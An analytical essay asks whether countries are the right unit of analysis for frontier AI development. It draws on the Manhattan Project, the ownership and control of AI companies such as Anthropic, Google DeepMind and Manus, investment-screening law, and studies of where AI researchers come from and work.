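# Is the nation-state the right unit of analysis for frontier AI development?

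## What the national race claim says and how to test it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do most of that work. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Google DeepMind belongs to Google's American parent company, Alphabet, and DeepSeek and Moonshot operate from China. People in the field call these organisations AI companies or labs.

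An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and machines to run them on has the model. Some companies publish their weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Computing power, which the field calls compute, comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the dominant approach of the past decade turns ever larger amounts of data and computing power into better performance, so a company that runs short of chips will struggle to improve its models.

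Governments, companies and researchers often describe frontier AI development as a race between countries, above all the United States and China. The strong form of this description, the national race claim, is that frontier AI is best understood as a contest in which each country acts as one competitor. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall and colleagues quote this recommendation and also President Trump's statement in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They oppose racing because it could end in defeat, war or humans losing control of AI, but they keep the national description, since the parties in most of their argument are still the United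 States and China.

AI companies also describe AI development as a race between nations. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes what companies wrote to the government while officials were preparing the plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote of a "global AI competition". Companies may gain lighter regulation by arguing this way, which is a reason to check the claim but not evidence that it is wrong.

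### The country as a unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is the entity about which a study or argument draws conclusions. The unit is a country in "China is six months behind" and a company in "DeepSeek is six months behind." The level of analysis, by contrast, is the scale at which one looks for an explanation. Scholars of international relations usually distinguish the levels of the individual leader, a state's domestic politics and the international system.

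The unit of analysis is easy to confuse with the level of explanation. If someone asks why the United States loosened its AI rules, the unit is the United States, but the answer might lie in a president's convictions, lobbying by companies or rivalry with China. Pointing to the lobbyists therefore changes the level of explanation without showing that the country is the wrong unit. To show that, a critic has to show that the conclusion about the country is false or empty because the capability or decision in question was never the country's.

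Wimmer and Glick Schiller's *Methodological Nationalism, the Social Sciences, and the Study of Migration* (2003) is the best-known account of how researchers choose the country as their unit of analysis without noticing that they have made a choice. They define methodological nationalism as the habit of treating the nation-state as the natural unit of comparison and equating society with it, and they distinguish three forms.

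*Ignoring* leaves nationalism out of the analysis, as classic sociology did when it expected modern life to wear national feeling away. A forecast that derives future AI capabilities from data and compute alone would do the same. It may get the technology right and still leave out a belief that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found in US hearings of 2023 and 2024, that American companies do necessary work for the country's culture, values and interests by building AI. Industry representatives laid out this connection, and a number of senators took it up.

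*Naturalization* is the assumption that national borders mark off the thing to study. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) comes close to this. Its introduction starts with China's 2017 goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, then says the question of who is ahead arises "Naturally, as with any competition". The paper looks for a more rigorous way to compare the two countries but does not justify comparing them. Wimmer and Glick Schiller trace the habit partly to statistics, because government departments produce nearly all of them and sort them by country before researchers use them.

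*Territorial limitation* means studying only what happens inside one state's borders. A history of the Chinese technology company Huawei that covered only events in China would miss the US decision to cut off the company's supply of advanced equipment, which hurt it more in AI hardware than any other decision.

All of these are faults in how someone reached a conclusion, and careless reasoning can still reach a true one. Whether the country is the right unit of analysis for frontier AI depends on whether the national race claim's assumptions are true.

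### Five premises

People who make the claim seldom spell out what it rests on. It seems to need the following:

1. Capabilities can be credited to countries. If a company in California trains the best model, the United States has the best model.
2. The countries' efforts are separate, so that one can advance or stall without the other doing the same.
3. Each government directs its companies, or can do so when it matters.
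4. The countries want the same prize, and one country's gain is the other's loss.
5. What states do to each other therefore decides the outcome.

Critics of the national framing attack several of these at once. New America, a Washington think tank, describes a "techno-nationalism" that assumes China and the United States have distinct ways of developing technology and are in a largely zero-sum contest. This combines the idea of separate efforts with that of a common prize. In *China in Global Tech Discourse*, Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak object to accounts that paint China as a monolith and make its state the unit of analysis. Their objection applies mostly to government direction, because if Chinese companies, ministries and researchers want different things, "China" has no single strategy to predict.

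The premise that national efforts are separate could still be true. A column published around 2021 on the website of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reports that funders based in China put $1.9 billion into American AI companies between 2000 and 2020, only 2.4% of the total investment. This evidence is more convincing because the column opposes the national framing. However, the figure covers only disclosed investment and predates current models. Staff, chips and published research can also cross borders even when money does not.

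The last premise does not follow from the other four alone, because they could all be true while something other than relations between states set the pace. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the current race to AGI is between companies, most of them headquartered in the United States. If so, the companies would have much the same reason to hurry even if the US and Chinese governments stopped competing.

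### Holder, player and jurisdiction

A state can enter the story of frontier AI in three roles, and they do not need the same premises.

A state viewed as a *holder* is credited with capabilities, as in the claim "America leads." This claim holds only if capabilities can be credited to countries. Comparing two holders also requires their efforts to be reasonably separate, because otherwise the same researchers, chips or published models are counted for both.

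As a *player*, a state chooses whether to race, slow down, make an agreement or sabotage a rival. This role has the most demanding requirements. The government must be able to direct its companies, or it cannot carry out its strategy. The states must be pursuing the same prize, or they are not really competing. Their efforts must be separate enough that a state can slow its rival without slowing itself about as much. If the states' choices are to explain the outcome, the last premise must also hold. Whether capabilities can be credited to the state matters less, because a government can use capabilities it does not own, provided it can direct them.

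As a *jurisdiction*, a state makes law that binds those who build AI, and it needs none of the five to do so. It can license, fine or forbid a company that it does not direct, whose staff are largely foreign and whose model is not considered a national achievement. It only needs the company's people, offices, machines or customers to be within reach of its law. Where efforts are not separate, several states may have such reach over one company, which makes regulation more complicated but still possible. A country could therefore be a good unit for regulating AI even if it is a poor one for assigning credit or predicting a race.

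One defence of the player role does not require governments to direct anyone. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They consider the objection that American companies, not the government, have the strongest motive and ability to build such AI. They reply that the government can buy strategic capabilities from independent companies, as it began to do with awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI under a ceiling of $200 million. They add that ties may grow closer, and that rivals may believe in close ties even where few exist. They give the example of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers saw the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

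The point about belief is the strongest of these. If officials in Beijing see a lab's results as Washington's, the country may be the right unit for predicting what Beijing does next, though it could still be the wrong unit for predicting what the lab does next. The purchases are weaker evidence, because buying the use of a model doesn't let a customer decide what the company trains.

### The Manhattan Project as a test

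The commission called for a new Manhattan Project. The original project drew heavily on foreign people, ideas and materials, but we can still call the atomic bomb it built in 1945 American. Heavy use of foreign inputs is therefore not enough to rule out a national description.

The scientific case for the bomb came largely from Britain. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Austria and Germany, wrote the 1940 memorandum arguing that a small amount of uranium would be enough for a weapon. As Piccolo (2023) recounts in *Los Alamos and the British Mission*, both later worked at the Los Alamos laboratory in a British team of 19, several of them refugees. Frisch and two others from the team each led a group at the laboratory.

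The uranium was mostly foreign as well. According to the National Park Service, the head of a Belgian mining company shipped about 1,200 tons of Congolese ore to the United States in 1940, partly to keep it from Germany. By the start of 1947, the project had acquired about 9,100 tonnes of uranium oxide, about 68% of it from the Congo and another 11% from Canada.

The US government owned the plants and hired companies and universities to run them. The chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, for a fee of one dollar. OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a history from the US Department of Energy, records that DuPont insisted on complete control of the work, but that the contract gave all patent rights to the government. When DuPont asked to leave after the war, the Secretary of War pleaded with its president to stay. He declined, but the government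 kept the plant.

The claim that "one government directed it" needs a qualification. Under the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither the United States nor Britain could use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, and a joint committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian agreed the programme of work and allocated scarce materials. For the war years, one could reasonably treat the alliance as the unit of analysis. But the agreement also let the American President set the terms on which Britain would share in any post-war industrial or commercial advantages. After the war, the United States stopped sharing classified nuclear research with other countries. Piccolo writes that members of the British team lost access even to their own reports.

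Britain had only its share of uranium ore left to bargain with. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how President Truman refused Prime Minister Attlee the designs and assistance for a plutonium plant. An arrangement of July 1946 split all new uranium ore equally between the two countries. Ore piled up in Britain far beyond its needs while the American programme ran short, and in November 1947 the Americans decided to reopen talks. Under the settlement of January 1948, the United States got most of the available ore and Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, though the exchange was more restricted in practice than Britain wanted.

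Britain's scientists had contributed at least as much as its share of the ore, but only the ore gave Britain leverage over Washington, because future deliveries could still be withheld. Nobody could take back the Frisch–Peierls calculation once Americans knew it, or the ore shipped in 1940 once it was in an American warehouse. Foreign inputs alone therefore do not refute a national description. They count against it when the supplier can still withdraw them and the country cannot readily replace them, or when they give the supplier a say over the result.

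When this test is applied to frontier AI, the birthplace of an engineer whose work is already in a finished model matters little. Chips that a foreign supplier can stop delivering matter a good deal, as does who has effective control of the model, meaning the power to decide on its uses. The analogy is weaker on control, which is harder to keep over a model than over a bomb because a model is a file. Klaus Fuchs, another member of the British team, passed nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who copies a model's weights has the model and needs only the computers to run it.

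### Companies without a state

Writing about AI can also overcorrect by treating companies as if they had no state at all. Wimmer and Glick Schiller warned migration researchers against a similar mistake, "extreme fluidism", as well as against nationalist thinking. The column on CSET's website makes this mistake when it calls AI "theoretically borderless" because research is open, raw materials are cheap and the only major constraint is people's ability to learn. A few paragraphs later, it observes that the United States can cut Chinese companies off from the best equipment, as happened to Huawei. The column replies that such advantages can disappear quickly. That may be true, but a government that can stop a company's hardware supply for even a few years still affects that company's prospects.

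A company's freedom to refuse its government does not put it outside the state either. DuPont left Hanford against the government's wishes. In 1950, when the Atomic Energy Commission wanted new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, DuPont bargained again, asking for full responsibility for the plant and a letter from Truman confirming that national security required the work. It then took the job and ran the site until 1989.

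## Which country an AI company belongs to

DuPont was clearly American because its legal seat, head office and main laboratories were in Delaware, and one American family held the largest block of its shares. Frontier AI companies are often harder to assign to one country because their offices, researchers and shareholders are in different countries. Anyone who credits a country with its companies' capabilities therefore needs a rule for deciding which companies belong to it.

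### Six tests of nationality

At least six rules are in use:

- *Incorporation*: the country under whose law the company exists.
- *Headquarters*: the country where its senior managers work.
- *Research staff*: the country where most of the people who build its models work, whatever passports they hold.
- *Ownership*: the country of the shareholders, who have a claim on the profits.
- *Voting control*: the country of whoever can choose the directors. These may not be the largest owners, because a company can issue shares with many votes or none.
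- *Orders*: the government that the company must obey in practice, because that government can reach its people, machines, money or customers.

Several governments can meet the orders test for the same company. The table below applies the tests to six companies. The entry for Manus describes the company in early 2026, after the American company Meta bought it.

| Company | Incorporation | Headquarters | Research staff | Ownership | Voting control | Orders |
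|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | San Francisco | Mostly United States | Mostly American, with a large Japanese stake | OpenAI Foundation (American) | United States |
| Anthropic | United States | San Francisco | Mostly United States | Mostly American, with small state-owned foreign stakes | Founders, and a trust that elects most directors | United States |
| Google DeepMind | British company inside an American group | London | Britain and United States | Alphabet (American) | Alphabet | Britain and United States |
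| Mistral | France | Paris | Mostly France | French, Dutch and American | Not fully public | France and the European Union |
| ByteDance | Cayman Islands | Beijing | Mostly China | Mostly investors from outside China | Chinese founder, by most accounts | China, and the United States for TikTok there |
| Manus | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore | Meta (American) | Meta | China |

OpenAI and Anthropic are American on every test except ownership, where the answer is mixed. The orders test is especially clear for Anthropic. Wheatley (2026) reported in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* that a sudden export ban made the company switch off new models in June 2026. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions within weeks, according to ifeng's *OpenAI提议美政府持股引发关注 Anthropic被曝尚未进行类似讨论* (2026). None of Anthropic's outside investors has a comparable power.

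Mistral is incorporated in France, and its headquarters and staff are French, but some of its owners are foreign. American venture funds bought shares early on, and in September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for printing advanced chips, paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company.

### Google DeepMind in two countries

DeepMind started in London in 2010 as a British company. Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, a research group based in California. The merged lab kept its head office in London, so it is British if classified by headquarters but American if classified by ownership or voting control.

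DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google, the lab's American owner, for a legal structure that would make the lab more independent. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to one.

Britain still has some legal power over Google DeepMind. British law covers the lab's London staff and offices, and since January 2022 the National Security and Investment Act has let ministers block takeovers in 17 sensitive fields, including AI. The Act came too late to affect Google's purchase of the lab, but ministers could use it if Alphabet tried to sell. Blocking a sale is a much weaker power than choosing what the lab trains, so it would be a stretch to treat the lab's plans as British strategy.

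### Manus

Manus sells AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Its founding team includes Xiao Hong, Zhang Tao and Ji Yichao. The Chinese company Butterfly Effect developed the product.

In May 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. Manus then closed its offices in China, laid off employees and moved to Singapore, where Butterfly Effect also re-incorporated. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the move as a way around American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI companies.

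Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion, about four times Manus's earlier valuation of $500 million. According to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026), Chinese authorities opened an investigation shortly after the announcement, and Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law". In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the review. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, then ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

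Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that by June Meta had cut all operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". It also told users that it would delete data they had generated after 29 December 2025. In *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, published in the state-owned China Daily, Zhang (2026) called this a "rare unwinding" of a prominent cross-border technology deal. The founders took back control, but ownership remained unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions that could make Tencent, a Chinese internet company, the largest shareholder.

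Before the Chinese government's order, the company's incorporation and headquarters pointed to Singapore, and its ownership and votes pointed to the United States. The order overrode all four. China seems to have been able to enforce it partly because a company can change its address faster than its founders can cut their ties to a country. China Money Network describes Beijing's aim as keeping American firms from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property. That is a claim on people and their past work, and re-incorporation changes neither.

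The case supports only a limited conclusion. Beijing undid a sale, but nothing in these reports suggests that it chose what Manus built. Manus was also not a frontier lab, since its agent ran on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. American rules had helped push the company to Singapore, so two governments had shaped where it could go and who could own it.

### Foreign shareholders in American labs

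Anthropic is the easiest American lab to examine because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to describe its ownership in securities filings. The offer price valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). The main stakes are Amazon's 14.6% of the stock and Google's 13.4%, before a small dilution from extra shares, according to the final prospectus figures in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

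The known foreign stakes are much smaller. GIC, one of Singapore's two state investors, put more than $4.5 billion into three Anthropic funding rounds between September 2025 and May 2026. EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026) values its holding at about $15 billion at the offer price, roughly 1% of the company. GIC's statement on the May round (2026) also names Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed AI fund, as investors. The South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK hynix also took part. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the September 2025 round.

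SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, announced at the end of 2025 that it held about 11% of OpenAI. MGX has also been an investor in OpenAI since 2024.

Chinese investors were never prominent. They supplied 2.4% of investment in the United States up to 2020, and CSET found that their share never exceeded 3% in Europe, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or the United Kingdom. The column that reports these findings attributes them to Chinese money staying at home, "as if an invisible silicon curtain separated the U.S. and China". These figures are now dated, and they don't show how important investors from Singapore, Japan and the Gulf are.

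### Whether foreign money makes a lab less national

Anthropic argued in a policy paper of May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, objects that Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy, owns a slice of the company. This is a charge of inconsistency, and it could be fair even if Abu Dhabi had no influence at all. The argument that foreign money makes a lab less national needs more:

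1. Foreign investors, some of them arms of governments, own a significant part of the lab.
2. Owning part of the lab gives an investor influence over what it builds, sells or withholds.
3. Foreign investors would use this influence for purposes that the lab's home country does not share.
4. The lab is therefore less its home country's than it would be with only domestic money.

The premise about size is doubtful for GIC's 1% stake in Anthropic and more plausible for SoftBank's 11% stake in OpenAI. The premise about influence is harder to assess, because "owning part of the lab" can mean a claim on profits, a vote, a board seat or a promise of future money.

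The investment in Anthropic by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, has more than tripled in value, at least on paper. If American AI makes money, some of it will go to investors in Singapore, Tokyo and Abu Dhabi. These stakes affect which countries gain from AI, but a claim on profits doesn't give an investor access to a model's weights or a say over its customers.

Anthropic has separated votes from profits almost completely. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock. Amazon and Google hold Class N, which carries a full claim on profits and no votes except where the law requires them. A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Holders of ordinary Class A shares divide the other 49.9% and, according to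 the filing, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If GIC's shares are Class A, its stake carries less than 1% of the general vote.

Outside shareholders could decide a vote in some cases. Class N shares turn into voting shares if their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to cast the Class F vote, it follows the split among Class A holders. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. None of these rules favours foreign shareholders over American ones.

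Shareholders elect only three of Anthropic's seven board members. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no claim on profits, elects the other four. According to Zinner, the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of the board. The four trustees in October 2026 included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank in Washington. The trust may be the most American part of the company's governance, but the US government does not choose its members.

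Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined Google's investment in Anthropic in 2024 and concluded that it had not given Google material influence over the company. A passive fund with a 1% stake very probably lacks such influence too, since Google held a larger stake and was also a major supplier to Anthropic.

*Future funding.* Money that an investor has already paid a lab is like the Congolese ore that was already in an American warehouse. The investor can sell its shares, but it cannot take the cash back. Money it has not yet invested can give it leverage, and the frontier labs will need a lot of new funding.

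Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that is due in the year after September 2026. It expects to net about $117 billion from its share sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion. No single fund can therefore put much pressure on the company by refusing to invest next year. But the later commitments are several times larger than this cash, and Anthropic will have to meet them from revenue, loans or new investors.

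The conditions now attached to Anthropic's funding come mainly from American suppliers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie funding to revenue targets. Fortune (2026) reported that Google had promised up to $40 billion in April 2026, $30 billion of it dependent on milestones. After the November sale, $10 billion was left. The chip company AMD will pay up to another $2.5 billion as Anthropic receives and installs its chips, and Broadcom offers loans to cover the rent on equipment it supplies. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

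Anthropic also depends on these companies for sales. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's filing describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". If depending on others makes Anthropic less independent, most of that loss comes from its ties within the United States.

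Gulf money is still a reasonable concern. In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that investors could gain some soft power from an implicit promise to invest in later rounds. Foreign investors can also attach significant conditions to their money. When SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, it reserved the right to cut the total to $20 billion unless OpenAI restructured its for-profit business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October.

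Yet SoftBank asked for what a shareholder of any nationality might want, a more conventional company with clearer returns. American investors in an earlier round had also pressed for a restructuring. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California before it could restructure, and they obtained commitments on safety and on the foundation's control of the board. So although SoftBank's money gave OpenAI a reason to restructure, American law limited the form the new company could take.

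This weakens the premise that foreign investors want something different. It also shows that the conclusion assumes domestic money would tie a lab to its country. Amazon's shareholders have no duty to carry out American policy. The Financial Times reported, according to ifeng, that OpenAI discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. Unless that stake came with special rights, it would give Washington no more control over OpenAI than GIC's stake in Anthropic gives Singapore over Anthropic.

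### Foreign money in Chinese labs

Ownership can be a poor guide to which country an AI company belongs to. By ownership alone, ByteDance, which owns TikTok and trains its own AI models, would not be a Chinese company. The company says that global institutional investors hold about 60% of it and that its founder and employees hold the rest. The investors include American firms such as Susquehanna and General Atlantic.

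The legal structure explains why owning shares gives foreign investors so little control. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses, so foreigners buy shares in a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Contracts entitle that company to profits from businesses in China that Chinese citizens or companies formally own. The investors rely on Chinese courts and regulators to respect these contracts. Washington's one major success with ByteDance was forcing it to give up control of TikTok's American business, and it did so through a law that threatened access to American users and app stores, not through the votes of American shareholders.

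Other Chinese labs have less foreign money or got it from different places. DeepSeek grew with funding from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with the same founder. Prosperity7, the venture arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco, invested in the Chinese lab Zhipu in 2024. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority bought shares in MiniMax, another Chinese lab, when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Abu Dhabi's state investors thus own shares in both American and Chinese labs and could profit from AI whichever country leads.

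### How states screen investment

Foreign shareholders have so little control over American labs partly because American law discourages them from seeking it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can review any deal that would give a foreigner control of an American business. The president can block such a deal or order the buyer to sell.

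A 2018 law extended these reviews to some minority stakes in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can review a minority stake if it brings the investor any of the following:

- access to technical information that is not public;
- a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director;
- a part in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data.

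A purely passive stake falls outside this extension. Investors must give advance notice of some deals, including those in which a largely state-owned foreign investor takes 25% or more of the votes in such a company. Sovereign funds therefore have a good legal reason to accept shares without a board seat or inside information. Foreign investment in American labs is mostly passive, partly because of these government rules. CFIUS has acted on small investments too. In 2023 it reportedly made Prosperity7 sell its shares in Rain AI, an American chip start-up.

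Other states have similar powers, including Britain under its 2021 Act. French law lets the economy minister block a non-European investor from acquiring more than 25% of the votes in a company that works on AI. This protects Mistral from an outright American purchase but doesn't stop Americans from buying smaller stakes. China used its review of foreign investment against Meta.

Restrictions on outward investment are newer and rarer. The US rule in force in December 2026, which took effect on 2 January 2025, covers American investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. It prohibits some deals and requires notice of others. For AI, which requirement applies depends mostly on the number of computing operations used in training. The rule prohibits investment above 10<sup>25</sup> operations and requires the investor to notify the Treasury above 10<sup>23</sup>.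 The limits are stricter for models that have military uses or are trained on biological data. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) adds that Americans may not knowingly direct a foreigner to make an investment that they could not make themselves.

In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. Steptoe notes that the Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries of concern. According to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025), the Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations, and the existing rule applies until they take effect.

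The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), it would prohibit American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has mostly been relaxed about technology controls. But *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the rule would apply only above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases.

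To restrict investment in Chinese companies, the US Treasury has to define which companies are Chinese. Its current rule counts a company as Chinese if it is incorporated in China or has its headquarters or principal place of business there. A company also counts if Chinese citizens, companies or government bodies together hold at least half of its shares, its votes or the voting power on its board. A start-up that moves from Beijing to Singapore therefore stays Chinese as long as its Chinese founders keep at least half the votes, even if they live in Singapore too. The Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would keep existing definitions where they fit the new law.

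## Where AI researchers come from and where they work

Studies of AI talent can seldom go by citizenship, as the US Treasury does with a company's owners, because researchers list their degrees and employers in public but not their passports. "A country's talent" can mean any of four groups:

- its citizens;
- people who took their first degree there;
- people who work there;
- people who work for an organisation with its headquarters there, even if their own office is abroad.

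A researcher's country of education, place of work and employer's nationality can differ, as the career of the computer scientist Kaiming He shows. He took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate in Hong Kong, then joined Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article. There he and his colleagues published ResNet, a method for training much deeper neural networks, which is the most cited research of this century by the journal Nature's count. ResNet was Chinese by his first degree and place of work but American by his employer. He now has a tenured post at MIT and a second job at Google DeepMind, so his place of work is now American too.

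Most studies use the first degree as a stand-in for origin, because people usually earn it in the country where they grew up and it appears on almost every CV. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) calls it "a rough proxy". It misclassifies people who moved young, such as Fei-Fei Li, who grew up in Sichuan but counts as American because she went to university at Princeton. It also ignores later changes of citizenship, so someone who left Beijing after graduating at 22 and has held a US passport for twenty years is still counted as Chinese.

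The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that nearly half of the people who earn AI-relevant doctorates in the United States are non-citizens. That figure is useful for visa decisions, but it doesn't show where the graduates go next.

### The count of conference authors

The largest recent study is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of its China centre published in September 2026. NeurIPS 2025, one of the most selective AI conferences, accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 people, and the study covers the 10,280 whose careers Ma and Yang could trace from first degree to current employer. The career histories came from OpenReview, where authors submit their papers and enter their own career details (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). AI coding tools processed the data, and people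 checked the results.

The table gives the main results. The exact shares come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* and the Korean newspaper 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026).

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Authors working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Authors with a first degree from the United States | 19.8% | 13.3% |
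| Authors with a first degree from China | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| China-educated authors who work in China | 56.6% | 68.7% |
| China-educated authors who work in the United States | 31.8% | 21.2% |

These are shares of a conference that more than doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, from about 2,700 accepted papers to 5,823. If the number of authors grew roughly in line with papers, the number working in the United States rose by more than half. America's share fell because China's numbers grew much faster.

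The sample could also be skewed, since it includes only people who filled in a complete career history. An independent count suggests this did not distort the comparison much. In March 2026 The Economist reported on a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors. It found that 37% of the authors were at Chinese organisations and 32% at American ones. Both shares are a little lower than in the Carnegie study, but the ratio between them is almost the same.

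The 2022 baseline is less certain. Sheehan and Zhuang, who also work for Carnegie, put the American share that year at 42%, not 46.4%. Their figure comes from the Global AI Talent Tracker, a project of the now-closed think tank MacroPolo. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a random sample of 186 papers with 867 authors and a margin of error of 7%. Ma and Yang seem to have recounted 2022 with a larger sample. Their 1,460 China-educated authors from that year made up 46.3% of the total, which implies about 3,150 people. The two estimates are compatible given the margin of error, but America's share fell by 12 points from the newer baseline and by 8 from the older one.

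The Carnegie Endowment study reports that among researchers working in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by four points after 2022. Its counts imply a rise from about 32% to 36%. But the direction of the change depends on the baseline. MacroPolo's sample put the share at 38% in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and from that baseline the share would have fallen slightly. It is safer to say that a little over a third of the authors at American institutions have a Chinese first degree, up from 27% in 2019, and that nobody has shown a clear trend since 2022.

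### Why the stayers and the newcomers differ

Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 authors who had a Chinese first degree and worked at a US institution. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Of the ten who returned to China, two took senior posts at large technology companies, five became professors at leading universities and two founded start-ups, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot.

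In 2019, 56% of authors with a Chinese first degree were at US institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. By 2025, the shares were 21% and 69%. This is consistent with the 87% figure, which covers only people who had already moved to America by 2019, whereas the 69% includes people who never left China. The shares could change this much with very few people returning to China, provided that each new group of Chinese graduates is bigger than the last and more of its members stay.

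Evidence on arrivals supports this explanation. A Stanford report found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had dropped 89% since 2017, although more were still arriving than leaving (reported in Fortune, 2026).

However, more Chinese researchers are also returning home. The Economist found that 12% of Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree had returned to China by 2019, and 28% by 2025. Those figures cover degrees from any foreign country and include recent graduates, who have fewer ties to the place where they studied. Sheehan and Zhuang's result may therefore not hold for people who arrived in America after 2019, and their sample of 100 is small.

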